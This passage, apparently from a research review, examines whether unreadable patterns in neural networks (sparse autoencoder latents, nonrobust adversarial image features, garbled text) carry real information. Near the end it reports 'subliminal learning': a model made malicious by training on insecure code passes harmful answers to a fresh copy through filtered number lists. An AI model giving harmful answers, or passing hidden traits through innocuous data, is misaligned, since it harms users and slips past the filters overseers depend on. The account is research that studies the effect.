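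An expert's first impression can also be wrong. One of the three experts marked a latent as badly explained because few of the excerpts seemed to match the suggested description, "missing". On a closer look, the expert found the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to well explained. With more time, the experts might also have made sense of some of the other latents that seemed incoherent.

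### Does the nonsense come from the model or the autoencoder?

Kim and colleagues treat incoherent latents as failures of the autoencoder and recommend retraining it. But their experts could tell only that 20 excerpts had nothing obvious in common. They would also have labeled a latent incoherent if it tracked a real pattern that humans cannot perceive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the incoherent group might also include latents that have several meanings or that make sense only through their effect on the output.

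One way to separate these cases is to train the autoencoder again and see which latents reappear. A latent that reflects something definite in the model should reappear whatever the random starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. All the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent there pointed within about 46 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

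About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training lowered the unstable share at first, until it levelled off at around 8%.

Stable latents were easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which new excerpts would activate the latent. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Many unstable latents also made sense, but their descriptions tended to concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Among latents with reasonably good scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

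Gerasimov and colleagues don't think unstable latents are pure noise, because although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of the layer each time. To show how this could happen, they built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, while the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 independent features in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently each time.

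This resembles what happened when Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of an image network. An engineer who finds an unstable latent may have found a part of the layer that the model uses, but divided along meaningless directions. Studying the whole group of related latents might help, but examining that one latent more closely won't.

Part of the problem therefore comes from the autoencoder, and better training can reduce it. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new autoencoder from latents that had recurred across many runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the layer about as well as an ordinary one, and its average automatic interpretability score was slightly higher (0.850 versus 0.818). But instability probably can't explain most of the incoherent latents in Gemma. Even if every unstable latent were unreadable, that would make only 10% of latents unreadable, far below the 43% that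 were incoherent in Gemma. This comparison is loose because the models and autoencoders differ, and nobody has checked whether Gemma's incoherent latents are the unstable ones.

An autoencoder can also produce readable latents from a model that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and that automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2 and also found high scores. This is likely because a random network still gives each word a distinctive pattern of activations, so a latent can respond consistently to one word. The earlier result by Korznikov and colleagues concerned barely trained autoencoders, whereas here the language model was untrained.

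Retraining did distinguish the two models, because latents from the trained GPT-2 often reappeared across runs, while the share of stable latents fell sharply for the random one. Stability is therefore a useful check on whether a latent reflects something the model learned, although a stable latent may still be unreadable.

### Readable latents with gaps

Even a stable, well-described latent may fail to activate on text that fits its description. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens, using example texts instead of descriptions. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, 15 excerpts that activated the latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

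They began with 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in an autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped those that activated too rarely to supply 15 excerpts or that often stopped activating when the excerpts were cut short. That left 2,061, of which 1,347 had automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these apparently readable latents, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

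Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were poor imitations. They showed people 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent, unlabeled and mixed with real excerpts and unrelated ones. People judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, almost the same as the 83% for real excerpts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Gaps of this kind could arise because the latent fails to activate on arbitrary cases, as feature absorption would produce, or because it follows a real distinction that people can't see. In the second case, two texts look the same to a person but only one activates the latent, so the distinction is unreadable even though the latent's description is fine. Tian and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations, but they found that average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000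 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This fits the first explanation better, because a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of general ones, while the underlying model stays the same.

These averages compare well with the result from Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions. But Tian and colleagues had already removed many of the harder latents, and their new texts closely imitated real excerpts. Huang and colleagues worked from written descriptions, which might have been wrong.

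### Counting latents, variance or effects

The share of latents that is unreadable also depends on which latents are counted. In Tian and colleagues' sample, the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores are 65% of those that passed the filters but only 13% of the original 10,000. The filters removed latents that were rare or that depended on longer stretches of text, and the study does not report whether people could read them.

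Counting latents also treats one that activates on a single rare word as equal to one that activates constantly, and it ignores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The usual measure of how much it captures is explained variance:

EV = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the layer's average activation. The score is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always outputting the average. Gerasimov and colleagues' main autoencoder scored 0.892, so about 11% of the variation in the layer was missing from the reconstruction. Even perfect descriptions of the latents can't account for this part. It may contain readable features that the dictionary was too small to include, or patterns that don't break down into a few directions.

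An autoencoder can leave out less of the variance but have more unstable latents, or the reverse. When Gerasimov and colleagues allowed 80 active latents per token instead of 32, the share of the variance left out fell from 14% to 10%, but the share of latents that were unstable rose from 5% to 12%. The basic version, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, had about 62 active latents per token. Almost none of its latents were unstable (0.3%), but it left out 17% of the variance, which a comparison based only on the quality of the latents would miss.

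Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the model's behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. Combining this with the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They defined the verbalisable part of an activation as the part they could rebuild from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

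The verbalisable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. It accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance in the representation of a single concept. To compare its effect with that of the rest, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced part of its representation of the chosen item with the matching part of another item's representation. Swapping only the verbalisable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in 5% of trials, although they had scaled both changes to the same size.

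For other outputs, the verbalisable part hardly mattered. When the model had read a Spanish passage and was asked about a famous author in that language, swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest verbalisable directions badly damaged reasoning that required an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

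The other 90% of the variance isn't necessarily unreadable, because Gurnee and colleagues asked what the model can put into words, not what people can recognise in it. When the model breaks lines of text at the right width, it uses a count of the characters in the line. That count doesn't show up among the verbalisable directions, although people can easily understand it. The method also covers only concepts with single-token names. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder latents point along verbalisable directions, and that most of the others handle syntax and bookkeeping. Many of these syntax and bookkeeping latents should be describable.

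Someone repairing a model would benefit most from knowing what share of a particular failure runs through latents nobody can read. The nearest evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who set groups of latents to zero and measured the damage to the model's next-word predictions. Removing unstable latents did much less harm than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those activate. This suggests that unstable latents matter less to average performance, but a latent that rarely activates could still cause a rare failure. Kim and colleagues didn't test how their incoherent latents affect Gemma's output, so the 43% to 46% could include both latents with little effect and latents that contribute to some of Gemma's mistakes.

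## Do unreadable patterns carry real information?

In image classifiers, researchers can test whether unreadable patterns carry information by training a network on pictures whose labels match only patterns that people don't see. If the network then does well on ordinary pictures, the patterns must carry information about what the pictures show. The best-known test of this kind, and the one Casper relied on, is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The networks in that study did learn real information about what the pictures show, but it is less clear whether the patterns are beyond human perception or are fragments and mixtures of familiar ones.

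### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after somebody has altered each input in the most damaging way allowed:

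E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is the alteration, limited in size so that it is too small to notice. A nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for one feature and 0.3 for another. If the worst alteration lowers the first average by 0.1, it is still 0.7, so the feature is robust. If it lowers the second by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage use of the second feature, because the feature improves accuracy on the unaltered inputs used in training.

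The definitions don't mention people, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that brittle features are incomprehensible to humans. The argument has some force, because if an invisible change to a picture can reverse a feature, a person looking at the picture can't be tracking that feature's value. But a feature could be brittle and still respond to part of something visible, such as the exact texture of a dog's nose.

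### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then gave each training image a target class. In one version they picked the target at random, and in the other they used the next class in the list, so the target for every dog image was "frog".

Next, they altered each image in 100 small steps, each of which made the classifier more likely to give the target label. They limited the total change so that, if spread evenly, it would shift each colour value by less than 1% of its full range. The altered images look almost identical to the originals. They labelled each one with its target class, so the new training set would look full of mistakes to a person, and trained a new network on these images alone. Finally, they tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct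 labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
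| None (random guessing) | 10% | 11% |

The version with fixed labels is stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. In that training set, the visible shape of a dog always goes with the label "frog". A network that had learned from visible shapes would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right and gave the label paired with the visible shape in training only 16.2% of the time.

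As a control, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images using an adversarially trained classifier, which makes much less use of nonrobust features. A new network trained on those images, again with fixed labels, classified only 5.8% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label, so it had learned to match the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

These results show that not every adversarial alteration is a quirk of one network. The new network never used the original classifier's weights, yet what it learned from the alterations helped it recognise real dogs and frogs. It can't merely have memorised chance details of the training images, because it was tested on new photographs. On a separate test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained with random labels scored 55% and the one trained with fixed labels scored 44%.

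Nonrobust features could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images with fixed labels. The original classifier's adversarial examples were more likely to fool the types that learned more from those images, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar features.

The experiment does not measure how much an ordinary network depends on these features. A network may learn them when nothing else fits the labels but use them less when visible shapes fit too. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, so it gives a rough estimate of how much they contribute to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%, so most of the classifier's performance didn't require them.

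### The same test on medical images

The loss of accuracy can be greater on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) repeated the experiment with random target labels on five collections covering different kinds of scan, including PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate.

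Networks trained only on the altered images reached 59.24% accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images, compared with 11% for guessing. On a collection of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, they reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also beat chance on the other three collections.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially and tested them on images with artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and changes in contrast. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones on PathMNIST and on OctMNIST, another of the five collections.

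| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Removing a feature like the earlier X-ray unit that nobody can interpret may therefore lower accuracy on images like those in the training set but make the network more reliable when the images change. The pneumonia collection was an exception. Adversarial training didn't give the best results on its corrupted images, so an engineer would have to test each case.

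Nonrobust features may not explain the whole difference between the two columns, because adversarial training also changes other things about a network. Mouton and colleagues also point out that they tested small images and artificial corruptions, not scans from other hospitals. And they didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have closed part of the gap without removing any features.

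### Visible cues that leak into the alterations

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their replies. One response, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), raised a problem with the random labels. Altering an image towards "frog" might make it very slightly more frog-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. A network might then learn from these faint cues.

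In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues illustrated the problem with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an alteration can change by at most 0.1. The assigned label is also 1 for cat and −1 for dog. If the labels are random, the product of feature and label averages 0 at first. Moving each image's feature 0.1 towards its assigned label raises that average to 0.1, which is small but enough to learn from. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the product starts at −1 and the alteration raises it only to −0.9. The visible feature is still matched with the wrong label, so learning from it can't help the network classify ordinary images.

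Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 with ten simple features that are provably robust to small changes. A linear classifier that used only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs after training on the randomly labelled images, and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the images with fixed labels. Goh concluded that the fixed-label result stands but that the random-label result should be treated with caution. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, since a more complex classifier might find more visible cues.

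Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7%, but it may account for part of what Mouton and colleagues found, because they used only random labels. On CIFAR-10, the leakage Goh detected was about a quarter of the improvement over chance. If the share were similar on PathMNIST, most of the improvement would remain, but only a version of the experiment with fixed labels could confirm that.

### Alterations that really are bugs

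Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for image alterations that fooled the original classifier but not the other ten. These alterations fooled the original classifier about 99% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network less than 2% of the time. Ordinary adversarial alterations of the same size carried over 52% to 83% of the time, depending on how he measured size.

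He then repeated the experiment with fixed labels. A network trained on his special alterations labeled less than 3% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted label more than 70% of the time, because it had learned only the visible shapes. A network trained on ordinary alterations got 23.7% or 33.2% right, depending on how the size of the alterations was measured.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which a network is easy to fool although the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to separate nearly black images from nearly white ones when 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple robust rule exists, but a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer when each pixel was shifted by only 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The network was robust after a single pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

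Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account, because a new network learned nothing from the alterations that didn't carry over to other networks. Their reply is fair, and it means engineers can check whether a strange pattern is a bug without having to describe it, by testing whether it affects a second network and whether a new network can learn anything useful from it.

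Nakkiran's figures also make the original result look less stable. Under one measure of the alterations' size, networks trained on ordinary alterations followed the visible shapes more often than the nonrobust features (40.4% versus 23.7%), the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Accuracy with fixed labels has been above chance in each study, but it varies a lot with the size of the alterations and the details of training.

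### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from unlabeled images by matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its internal representation.

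They followed another procedure from the 2019 paper rather than using the relabelled images. This procedure takes two images and alters the second until it produces nearly the same activations as the first in a late layer of a trained classifier. The altered image gets the first image's label. If the classifier was trained in the ordinary way, the altered image still looks mostly like the second image, so its label matches features that people can't see, whereas adversarial training makes the result look more like the first image.

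For each training method, Li and colleagues divided a network's accuracy with the altered images by its accuracy with the originals. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for nonrobust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Nonrobust features were useful mainly for supervised training. Adversarial examples also carried over well between different types of supervised network but poorly between networks with different training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that nonrobust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

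This result shows that the features are less widely useful than visible shapes, but they could still carry information. A network learning to fill in missing patches never sees labels, so representing a faint pattern that predicts a label would help it little, and the visible content of the image would help much more. Anyone repairing a supervised classifier still has to deal with the features that supervised training produces. The result is more useful for predicting whether other kinds of model rely on similar features.

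### Fragments of familiar features

Nonrobust features may also be closer to visible ones than the alterations suggest. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, compared two possibilities. A nonrobust feature could respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, or to a small part of the object, such as a cat's whiskers, that predicts the class well but is easy to alter.

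To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers again trained networks on altered images with wrong labels, but tested them on images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. If nonrobust features were unrelated artefacts, they would be missing from the test images and couldn't help. If each class always received the same wrong label in training, the visible shapes would also mislead the network, so its accuracy should fall below chance.

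Networks trained with fixed labels scored above chance on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class set of small ImageNet photographs, where chance is about 11%, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. The CIFAR-10 effect is small, but it probably understates the connection, because the visible shapes led these networks towards wrong answers.

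At least some nonrobust features are therefore tied to things people can see, even though the alterations that exploit them look like noise. Network and human judgement may also overlap more than these alterations suggest. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people in some experiments guessed above chance which labels machines would give to adversarial images.

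### Patterns in the data or crowded layers?

Two theoretical accounts try to explain where the strange patterns come from. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) use a mathematical approximation to argue that they come from the data. If a network is extremely wide, training barely changes its internal features, and its output comes close to a weighted comparison with the training images:

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ Y

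X stands for the training images and Y for their labels. The function k measures how similar two images are from the network's point of view, and the matrix K holds the similarities between all pairs of training images. One can split K into independent directions v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The output then becomes a sum of separate features:

f(x) = Σ (1/λᵢ) (k(x, X) · vᵢ) (vᵢ · Y)

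Each feature depends on the data and the network's design but not on any particular training run. Tsilivis and Kempe found that some of these features are useful for classification but make no sense to people. This supports the idea that such patterns exist in ordinary image collections, but it is weaker evidence about real networks, which have finite width and change their features during training.

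The other account is based on superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, developed a suggestion from Elhage and colleagues that attackers exploit the false readings that overlapping features cause in each other. Suppose 100 features each overlap slightly with the "frog" feature, so that raising any one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading for frog. Raising all 100 together adds 0.5, which could change the answer. The alteration would look like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "frog".

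Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes networks easier to fool. They used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, and varied how often the features occurred, because networks overlap rare features more. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to fool, though vulnerability dipped temporarily when the features lined up in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks harder to fool and also reduced the overlap.

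The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can measure or adjust the overlap between their features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less overlap. In the last group of layers, strong adversarial alterations raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that an attack works by activating many features at once. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measurements are proxies and that they can't tell how much of the problem superposition causes.

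Casper had earlier objected that a network with more features might be easier to fool simply because an attacker has more useful features to exploit. The toy experiments weaken this objection somewhat, since adversarial training lowered the overlap without changing the data, but they don't rule it out for real networks, where the number of features is unknown.

Superposition could also fit the results from relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an alteration mixes features that are each useful, so a new network can learn from it. This explanation is theoretical, and they didn't repeat the relabelling experiment. If they are right, many of the noise-like patterns are mixtures that an engineer could in principle separate into parts that make sense. The kernel account could also be true of the same network, in which case some of those parts may be unreadable too.

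### How far Casper's verdict holds

Casper reviewed most of this evidence in 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples mainly exploit real features, at least in vision. He accepted that Nakkiran had produced some that were bugs, but noted that Nakkiran had to search for them specifically, which suggests that ordinary attacks do not find them.

The first part of this verdict still looks right. Faint visible cues can't explain the results with fixed labels, and the weak transfer to other training methods doesn't change what supervised networks learned. The evidence is much weaker for Casper's further conclusion that people probably can't explain these networks through features they grasp intuitively. The training experiments didn't have people study the features one by one. The work on fragments and superposition, part of which appeared after his review, suggests two ways a pattern could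 look like noise but consist of readable parts.

### Garbled text and hidden traits in language models

Text has no exact equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, because replacing even one token is visible. Researchers have instead looked for text that means something to a model but not to a person. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences from which language models could still recover the original meaning. The garbled text worked across different models and tasks.

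They also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of instructions and compared them with models fine-tuned on the normal versions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model chooses the better of two answers, the models trained on the garbled versions had an average win rate of 49.71%, almost exactly even. As in the vision experiment, the models learned something useful from training data that looked wrong to people, and the patterns weren't specific to one model.

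But the garbled sentences had ordinary meanings, which the researchers knew because they had the originals. Duan and colleagues found that the models ignore the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. The study therefore shows that models can read text that people find very hard to read, which is different from relying on a concept that people don't have.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a signal that is harder to read. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

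Harmful traits transferred the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, the model trained on them gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, versus less than 1% for control models. Filtering out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, didn't prevent this.

In both the owl and relabelling experiments, a new model learned something that appeared unrelated to its training data. But nonrobust image features carry over between different types of supervised network, whereas the traits generally failed to pass between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs moves the second model towards the first, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers therefore seem to carry information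 about the model that generated them, rather than a general pattern that represents owls.

Neither study shows that language models use unreadable patterns to predict ordinary text, which would be the closest match to the vision result. Li and colleagues found that nonrobust features in images were much less useful to networks that learned without labels. Language models also do most of their learning without separate labels, by predicting the next token, so this finding is a reason not to assume that they use such patterns.

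## Can an unreadable pattern be made readable?

A pattern can look like noise because of the network that learned it, the tool that displays it or the person who looks at it, and researchers have tried changing all three. Some patterns that seemed meaningless turned out to have simple descriptions that nobody had checked for. Others largely disappeared when researchers retrained the network, but that didn't explain them. In the newest approach, researchers train a language model to translate activations into English, but the translations are hard to check when nobody knows the right answer.

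### Training a network to use clearer features

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the average error small even after the most damaging alteration allowed to each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L_θ(x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training teaches a network to label images correctly even when they have been altered by a limited amount. Engineers mostly use it to protect networks from attack. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used it to influence which features a network learns. If people can't see any of the allowed alterations, a network that stays accurate despite them must be insensitive to some of the same things people are.

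They trained ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and, following Li and colleagues' procedure, altered one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of another. Again, the altered image generally resembled the second photograph only for the robust network. With that network, the procedure worked even when they started from random noise or when the second photograph showed something absent from the training data. Images with similar activations in the robust network therefore tended to have similar content.

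Individual units were also easier to interpret in the robust network. When Engstrom and colleagues constructed images to maximise a single unit's activation in the ordinary network, they often got meaningless patterns close to the starting image. With the robust network, the images showed recognisable features, and a unit produced the same feature from different starting images. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that most activated the unit, so it probably wasn't an artefact of the method.

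This evidence is mainly example images, which the researchers judged by eye. The human tests by Zimmermann and colleagues give it some support, since their adversarially trained network did comparatively well with synthetic images.

Making features clearer usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the reduction was larger on some of the medical images than on CIFAR-10. A more basic problem for someone repairing an existing classifier is that the robust network is a different network, so a clear picture of one of its units doesn't reveal what a unit in the failing classifier responds to. If that unit detects a faint but real sign of disease, adversarial training may produce a network that ignores the sign.

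### Describing what a latent does

Other researchers have changed how they describe the model's features rather than changing the model itself. The usual method, collecting text that activates a latent, works badly for latents that activate on a large share of text. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce latents that are rarely active, but some activate on 10% to 50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these dense latents were just a by-product of training.

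Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training procedure were responsible, the new autoencoder should have learned dense latents again. It learned far fewer, and removing the same number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model.

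Sun and colleagues then looked for roles that a reader of excerpts would probably miss. Some latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The excerpts that activate them share no topic, but measuring the correlation between activation and position makes the pattern obvious. Other latents make the next token more likely to start with a particular letter, and these made up 20% of the dense latents in layer 25. Removing another pair of latents made the model more confident, with its next-token probabilities less spread out.

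The strangest group of latents seems to have no fixed topic. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether such latents affected the model's output, Sun and colleagues pushed its activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

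"Whichever of the two current topics is active" might be the right label for these latents, since a specific topic such as "casinos" would be wrong almost everywhere. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the latents represent some general property that people can't interpret. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents overall and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with examples altogether. Multiplying a latent's direction d by the model's output weights W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

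scores = norm(d) W_U

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before calculating its output. The latent makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the encoder and the model's input weights gives the tokens that tend to activate the latent.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. On average, 24% of the latents in a layer of Gemma-2-2B passed, and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could have passed. The shares can't be added to the share of latents that Kim and colleagues' experts judged well explained, because some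 latents may pass both tests.

The token lists did predict what the latents do. Liu and Deng set latents with coherent token lists to zero and compared the effect on each one's top token with the effect of removing a similar latent that had no coherent tokens. The latent with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The neuron descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested did much worse on a comparable check. Part of the difference comes from the method, because Liu and Deng based their descriptions on the latents' direct effect on the output.

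A latent may have a precise function even when the tokens that activate it show no coherent pattern. Attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on, and Liu and Deng found latents that strongly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Removing a latent that directs attention from its own position typically changed that attention at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent did. For latents that attract attention from later positions, the typical ratio was at least 9. An engineer could test a description such as "draws attention to this position", but that description leaves out what the position contains and why the model needs it.

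### Testing and teaching the people who read

People may be able to read more than researchers assume. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects. For each pattern, people saw AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and tried to pick AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 48% of trials.

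A yellow blob might look more like a bagel than a pinwheel because of its colour alone. To make the task harder, Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "pinwheel". People still preferred AlexNet's first choice more often than chance for 71% of the patterns. When people could choose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among the five they chose most often for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

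Another test used eight images that look like television static. People saw all eight at once and matched them to labels such as "robin", with photographs of each object for reference. For every image, people chose the network's label more often than expected by chance, and for six of the eight it was the label they chose most often. On very close inspection, though, many of these images contain a small object near the centre, so people may have found something visible in the static.

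*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a later study, disputes how much these results mean. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between people and between images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the available answers. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom agreed with it.

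Both findings can be true. People can sometimes detect a cue that a network uses, but choosing the right label from a short list doesn't show that they would have noticed the cue unprompted. It also doesn't show that they could predict the network's response to other images, which an engineer needs to do.

Most of these patterns are also quite different from the faint alterations that carried information in the relabelling experiments. Zhou and Firestone did test altered handwritten digits, and people guessed the network's mistaken answer more often than chance for 73% of them, but some alterations changed as many as 14% of the pixels. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations closer to the faint kind and found that they can sway people's choices, which suggests that human vision isn't completely insensitive to such patterns. But a slight influence on people's choices doesn't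 show that they can recognise the pattern, let alone describe it.

Experts may be able to learn patterns that untrained people can't see. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes a way to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to chess experts. The method locates a concept inside the network, checks that it influences the network's behaviour, and translates it into a form that people can use. Grandmasters learned some of these concepts with the help of chess puzzles.

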